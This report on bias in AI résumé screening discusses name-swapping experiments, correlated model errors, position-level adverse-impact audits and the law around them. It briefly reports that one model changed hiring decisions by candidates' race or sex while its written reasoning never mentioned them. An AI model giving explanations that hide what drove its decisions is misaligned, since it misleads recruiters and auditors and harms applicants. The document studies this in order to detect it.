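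A recruiter would not have noticed the bias by reading the models' explanations. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the models' internal calculations. They found the pattern of activity that distinguished Black from White candidates and set it to the midpoint for everyone, which kept gaps below 2.5 points. Employers and vendors that rent a closed model can't use this method because they don't have access to the model's internals.

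Vohra and Ravikiran tested newer models with minimal prompts. Karvonen and Marks used fuller prompts, but their models dated from 2025 or earlier. The newest models may stay neutral when a prompt includes a real company's details and calls for strict selection, but neither experiment tested this.

### Differences between jobs

None of these experiments reports the share of jobs in which a model would show adverse impact, so none can be compared directly with the Stanford figure of one position in ten. Results do seem to vary by job. In Wilson and Caliskan's tests, White names had the advantage for most combinations of model and occupation, but Black names did for a few. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested Indian names and found no overall effect, but for one senior legal résumé, the model Nemotron gave "Sneha Yadav" a score of 78 and "Sneha Jha" 55. The paper concludes that employers should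 validate a model for each job profile, which is sound advice even though one pair of scores is only anecdotal evidence.

The totals that Gao and colleagues published could hide differences of this kind. GPT-5.4-mini approved only the White-named candidate in 871 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 904, so the differences nearly cancel out. Those totals could come from a model that was erratic about borderline candidates, or from one that favored White names for finance jobs and Black names for warehouse jobs. Each posting had only four pairs, too few to test alone, but grouping the 6,006 postings by occupation would help distinguish between these explanations.

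GPT-oss-120b is a more extreme case. For about 45% of the candidates it accepted, it rejected an application that was identical except for the name. Some of this may be randomness unrelated to names, because a model can give different answers to the same request even at its most predictable setting. Running each application twice with the same name would show how much is random.

Résumé summaries written by language models may add to the instability. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, analyzed nearly a million summaries by four models. When the name changed, the facts stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied slightly, mostly at the extremes. In a simulated hiring decision based on the summaries, these differences made outcomes less stable in both directions but did not consistently hurt one group. An audit that compares only average selection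 rates could miss this instability.

### Different models, similar mistakes

Employers could avoid a monoculture by buying from different vendors, but only if the vendors' models disagree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that they often don't. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models from different companies. Better models may therefore make employers' decisions more alike.

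The researchers had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and rated a quarter of the combinations themselves. They defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and the human rating. For two typical models from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65. That probably overstates how much the models' mistakes overlap, because if the human rated a good résumé too low, both models would appear to have made the same error.

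The researchers then simulated up to 20 employers with the same job opening, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If every employer used the same model, the same 75% of applicants would get no interviews. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% would get none ($0.75^{20}$). When the employers used different language models, around 20% of applicants still got no interviews.

Using different models helped a great deal, but far less than independent decisions would have. As with pymetrics, some of the people rejected everywhere may have been a poor fit. All the employers were also filling the same job, whereas real applicants can try for different ones. Still, the simulation shows that someone rejected by one vendor's language model shouldn't count on an independent assessment from the next. The second assessment is even less likely to be independent if both vendors built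 their products on the same underlying model.

Kim and colleagues also tested the theory that similar screening can help applicants who get offers. In simulated job markets, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every employer used the same model. Sending many applications also mattered less. Someone who applied to 30 employers was about twice as likely to be hired as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times when employers decided at random. These benefits are market averages, and they don't extend to an applicant whom every model ranks low.

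### Invented names and real applicants

Name-swapping tests isolate the effect of a name, but only for invented applicants. Deployment data like the Stanford team's show outcomes for real people without isolating the cause. The two methods can give opposite results for the same screener. Suppose a model recommends 80% of applicants who have worked for a famous company and 40% of the rest. Half of the White applicants and a tenth of the Black applicants have worked for one. The model also favors Black names by 2 percentage points. A name-swapping test would find a small bias in favor of Black applicants, but the model would recommend 60% of White applicants and 46% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.77. The important question would then be whether working for a famous company predicts job performance, which neither method tests.

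The study by Anzenberg and colleagues is the closest to deployment data for language models. They work for Eightfold, the vendor sued in *Kistler*, and used about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. They removed names and other personal details, then compared nine general-purpose models with Eightfold's own. The table gives impact ratios for the four largest groups in the Stanford data:

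| Group | Eightfold's model | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.957 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| White | 0.989 | 0.895 | 0.859 |
| Hispanic | 0.996 | 0.936 | 0.705 |
| Black | 0.988 | 0.860 | 0.810 |

The lowest ratio of selection rates between racial groups was between 0.64 and 0.81 for each general-purpose model, even though the models did not see names. The gap between Black and White candidates was modest, with a ratio of 0.96 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama 4 Maverick. The low ratios come mostly from comparing other groups with Asian candidates, whom these two models rated highest. In the pymetrics data, however, Asian applicants were among the groups the tool disadvantaged.

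Eightfold had an obvious interest in the result. The accuracy comparison may also favor its model, because the researchers counted candidates as successful if they reached an interview or offer, and Eightfold's own scores may have influenced who did. The audit pooled results across jobs, so the ratios may partly reflect which jobs each group applied for, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate this from bias. Eightfold's model could also be unfair in some jobs despite its pooled ratio of 0.957.

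Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to combine realistic applicants with a way to find causes. They generated 60,884 résumés for five occupations, using US population statistics so that education, experience, names and home states varied together roughly as they do among real workers. They then divided the difference in scores between two groups into three parts:

$$\text{total} = \text{qualifications} + \text{names and addresses} + \text{remaining direct effect}$$

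If men scored 3 points higher because of their work experience and 3 points lower for other reasons, the effects would cancel out and an ordinary audit would find no difference. The researchers tested 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and either race or sex. In six, significant effects largely canceled out in this way. In 53, qualifications affected the scores, and so did names or addresses.

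A model given only a résumé can't respond to anything that isn't on it, so the "direct" effect probably reflects details that the researchers' broad categories missed. Yu and colleagues treat gaps due to education and experience as potentially defensible, but an employer would still have to show that the job needs those qualifications. In *Griggs*, the case that established disparate impact, the Supreme Court rejected a high-school diploma requirement, among others.

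## How an audit by position would work

A position-level audit works the same way whether the hiring tool uses a language model or a set of games. Vendors already have the records the audit needs, except for race, which many applicants don't state.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors make it standard to measure adverse impact separately for each position, adapting the method to the data they have. An audit of a single job would stay the same, an employer with several jobs would test each one, and a vendor would test each job at each client. The researchers note that this may contradict New York City's guidance.

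### Looking across employers

Testing one position can't show that the same person is being rejected everywhere, so the researchers also want agencies to track outcomes across employers, which they call market surveillance. The EEOC's annual EEO-1 reports, from companies with at least 100 employees, don't help because they contain only totals for current staff. A discrimination agency may also lack the authority to investigate if the people a tool rejects everywhere don't share a race, sex or age group.

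Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, which show how the same applicants did at many employers. If privacy concerns prevent agencies from linking people's applications, they could look for longer job searches in the Current Population Survey, a government survey of households. The vendors' records would be far more useful, because a household survey can't show which software, if any, turned someone down.

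The EEOC is collecting less data. In July 2026 the Trump administration moved to drop the EEO-1 requirement, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). Hsu (2026) reported on 8 December, in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*, that the commission had voted 2–1 to end it. Position-level audits don't depend on EEO-1 reports, but the vote makes new federal monitoring of hiring look unlikely for now.

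The researchers also recommend that agencies find out how common monocultures are. If HireVue had a long outage, hiring could stall at thousands of employers. Competitors that share a vendor, and perhaps pool their data to train its models, might also compete less for staff. The second concern is more speculative, since the evidence Bommasani and colleagues cite for it comes from pricing. Counting each vendor's clients would be a start, but they warn that market share is a poor guide to how similar the decisions are, because one vendor's models can differ a lot and models from different vendors can reject the same people.

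Their last recommendation is that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access to data. The model is the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires this of online platforms with at least 45 million EU users. Legislators couldn't use the same threshold for hiring tools. The pymetrics data cover only 3.4 million applicants worldwide over four years, so a law would need another measure of size, such as the number of employers a vendor serves.

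### What employers can do themselves

Bana gave HCAMag three steps that an employer can take without any new law.

1. *Advance a small random sample of the applicants the tool would have rejected, and track how they perform.*
2. *Require the vendor, by contract, to report selection rates for each position and demographic group.*
3. *Connect the screening records to the performance records, which most companies keep in separate systems.*

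The random sample shows how people the tool would have rejected perform, which ordinary audits do not measure. If they do as well as the people the tool recommended, Bana said, the tool "is generating artificial scarcity". She told Smith that employers should probably repeat the exercise regularly, because the work changes faster than the algorithm.

The average position in the Stanford data had about 1,000 rejections. If an employer advanced 5% of those applicants, it would interview 50 more people, and if it hired one in ten of them, it would have five people whose work it could assess. It would have to combine many positions or several years to learn much, and even then the sample might include few Black applicants. Deliberately choosing more Black applicants would improve the statistics but would also mean treating applicants differently by race. An employer could therefore probably find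 out whether the tool works at all long before it found out whether the tool works equally well for each group.

Linking the two sets of records is of little use without the random sample, because nearly everyone with a performance record would have passed the screen. With the linked records and the sample, an employer could check what Raghavan and Kim call *subgroup calibration*, which is whether people with the same score perform equally well regardless of group. They want audits to report this before a tool goes into use, along with the model's accuracy overall and for each group. Developers can do so when their training data include how people performed. The pymetrics models would be harder to check this way, because their comparison players had no performance ratings.

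The contract is the easiest of the three steps. Bommasani similarly told Smith that vendors should measure adverse impact separately for each model and that employers should ask for the results. Results for a model can differ from results for a position, since one model can serve several positions and fail in only one of them.

### Positions with too few applicants

Suppose a tool recommends 58% of 300 White applicants for a job and 40% of 30 Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.69, well below the four-fifths line. But z is about 1.9, just short of the required 1.96, so the position does not count as having adverse impact. With 60 Black applicants and the same rates, it would count. The table gives these two cases and three variations.

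| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio | Size of z | Adverse impact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Black applicants | 174 of 300 | 12 of 30 | 0.69 | 1.90 | No |
| One fewer recommended | 174 of 300 | 11 of 30 | 0.63 | 2.24 | Yes |
| 60 Black applicants | 174 of 300 | 24 of 60 | 0.69 | 2.56 | Yes |
| The same job split into two postings (each) | 87 of 150 | 12 of 30 | 0.69 | 1.81 | No |
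| The first case over two years | 348 of 600 | 24 of 60 | 0.69 | 2.68 | Yes |

With 30 Black applicants, a different outcome for one person would change the audit's result. If the tool's long-run rates are 58% and 40%, an audit of this size would find adverse impact a little less than half the time, and one with 60 Black applicants would find it nearly three-quarters of the time.

The fourth row shows how an employer could avoid a bad result by dividing one job into two postings. Raghavan and Kim warn of a similar tactic in audits before deployment: a firm may prefer a small dataset because it is less likely to give a significant result. An auditor therefore needs to decide in advance when two postings count as the same job.

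The simplest improvement is to label the first row "inconclusive" instead of a pass. The gap is 18 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so the data are consistent with any gap from zero to 36 points. With the new label, the employer would know to keep monitoring the job.

### False alarms across hundreds of positions

A vendor that tests every position will also get false alarms. If it has 400 positions and none of its models treats the groups differently, z will still fall outside ±1.96 by chance in about 20 of them, with about half of those results going against the group in question.

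The four-fifths rule removes most of these false alarms from large positions. With 2,000 applicants in each group and selection rates around 58%, a gap of three points is enough for significance, but the impact ratio is still about 0.95. The rule doesn't help with small positions, because with 300 applicants in one group and 60 in the other, any gap large enough to be significant also gives a ratio below 0.8. So the false alarms will mostly come from small positions, which are also where the significance test misses real disparities.

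A false-discovery correction, like the one in the Stanford study, reduces false alarms but makes the audit miss more real disparities. In the example above, about 33 Black applicants are enough for z to reach 1.96. If the correction raises the threshold to 2.7, reaching it takes about 70.

The correction also makes the result for one position depend on which others the auditor tests with it. A position with a z of 2.75 counts as significant in a batch of 772 where 99 others have stronger evidence against them. An average employer in the study had 11 positions. If the auditor tested only those 11 and the other ten looked fine, the same position would need a z of about 2.8 and would not be flagged. A vendor could also make its failures harder to detect by adding hundreds of balanced positions to the batch. The auditor should therefore choose the batch before seeing any results and report the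 uncorrected figures too. A regulator deciding where to look more closely can tolerate some false alarms, but a public list of failing employers would need the stricter standard.

Grouping similar jobs helps with both problems because it leaves fewer tests, each with more people. If an employer fills the same job in three cities, and each city has the numbers in the table's first row, the combined z is about 3.3. The auditor should measure the gap within each city before combining the results, so that differences in where people apply can't create or hide a gap.

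Jobs grouped together in an audit have to be similar. In the Stanford data, grouping by broad occupation hid nearly all the adverse impact. Even the same job can differ by place, and Raghavan and Kim warn that a model with equal selection rates in New York City may not have them in Atlanta or Phoenix. Grouping one employer's postings for the same job seems safe enough if they all use the same model and cut-off and the auditor also publishes the figures for each posting.

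Pooling over time, as in the table's last row, keeps the job the same. But the tool screens people for another year before the audit can flag it, and if the vendor retrains the model during that year, the result will combine two models.

### Race data, privacy and cost

None of these methods works if applicants don't state their race, and most applicants in the Stanford data did not. Employers control much of this, since they decided whether pymetrics could ask. Some tools could guess race from names, but guessing adds errors, and the Stanford team had no names. A better rule would make employers offer a voluntary survey, keep the answers from recruiters and publish the response rate for each position. Without such a rule, an employer can avoid a position-level audit by never asking applicants their race.

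Privacy is a more serious problem for positions with few applicants. If a published table shows that two Native American applicants sought a job and the tool recommended neither, anyone who knows that one of them applied learns that person's result. The auditor can leave such figures out of the public version and still give them to the regulator. Researchers don't need names. Under the agreement for the Stanford study, pymetrics supplied de-identified records, and the university had to keep them on encrypted devices, log who had access and avoid anything that would re-identify an applicant. Linking a person's applications across employers is riskier, because a long list of them may identify the person even without a name.

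The calculation itself would cost little, because the vendor has the records and the formulas are simple. The main expense would come afterwards, when an employer has to investigate each flagged position and perhaps pay for a validation study. That expense is a good reason to control false alarms, but it doesn't justify skipping the test.

### Legal risk

An employer that calculates these figures may be creating evidence against itself, although some lawyers say that having no figures is also a risk. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Job Bias Rules Carry 'Backdoor' Mandate for Audits* explains that California's civil rights regulations don't require bias audits, but that whether an employer tested for bias can be evidence in a discrimination case. One defense lawyer called this "kind of a backdoor way of mandating a bias audit". The law firm Reed Smith advises that voluntary audits can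 help employers show compliance and defend against lawsuits.

This answer is convincing for an employer that acts on what it finds. An employer that finds a ratio of 0.6 and keeps using the tool is probably worse off than if it had never run the audit. Legislators could protect employers that run audits, but Raghavan and Kim oppose letting a passed audit shield a firm from later claims, because that would give firms more reason to manipulate the audit.

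Fixing a flagged model can carry legal risk. Many techniques for reducing bias use each person's race as an input, and Raghavan and Kim report that developers mostly avoid these in hiring for fear that a court would treat them as discrimination. Vendors more often remove features, as pymetrics did. But Bana told Smith that bias from behavior that stands in for race is hard to remove "without explicit adjustments to the trained models". The Justice Department's opinion on disparate impact will make vendors even more cautious.

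Measuring a disparity doesn't change how the tool treats any applicant, and an employer can respond to the disparity without considering race. It can check whether the scores predict performance, reconsider which employees the model learns from, or stop using the tool for that job. Lynn Clements of the consultancy Berkshire Associates told SHRM, the human resources association, that even under the Justice Department's opinion, employers are expected to have legitimate business reasons for procedures with unequal effects. She and others there advised employers in August 2026 to keep testing.

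### Whether vendors will share data again

Bommasani and colleagues worry that their own study "may discourage the voluntary data sharing and demographic data collection" it relied on. They have good reason to worry, because Pymetrics twice gave outsiders unusual access and, after getting an audit it could advertise the first time, got headlines about racial bias the second. Bana says that most vendors keep their data private, and those vendors have attracted no such headlines.

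This is the best argument for mandatory access, because under a rule that applied to every large vendor, the most open one would no longer be penalized for its openness. In the meantime, employers could get some of this access through their contracts with vendors. A lawyer quoted by SHRM recommends terms on documentation, data retention and cooperation with audits. Such terms would give the figures to the employer but not to researchers or applicants, and a small employer may have little power to insist on them.

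### Adoption since May 2026

No regulator, auditor or vendor appears to have adopted position-level reporting since the study came out. The response has mostly been advice, such as DirectEmployers (2026) urging its members in June to monitor adverse impact for each position and saying that Title VII already requires it. That overstates the law, because the instruction to keep records for each job comes from the Uniform Guidelines rather than the statute. The EEOC has sent a proposal to rescind those guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The agency had already removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website in January 2025. The guidance was still missing in March 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Federal Government Quietly Removed Its AI Hiring Guidance* (2026).

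New York and New Jersey, by contrast, have recently expanded liability for disparate impact, and Illinois and Maryland have written it into statute, SHRM reports. These changes give employers a reason to check individual jobs but don't require them to publish the results. "Everything feels quite voluntary right now," Bana told HCAMag in June. Harver and its auditor could add a table of results by position to their next New York City audit without a change in the law.
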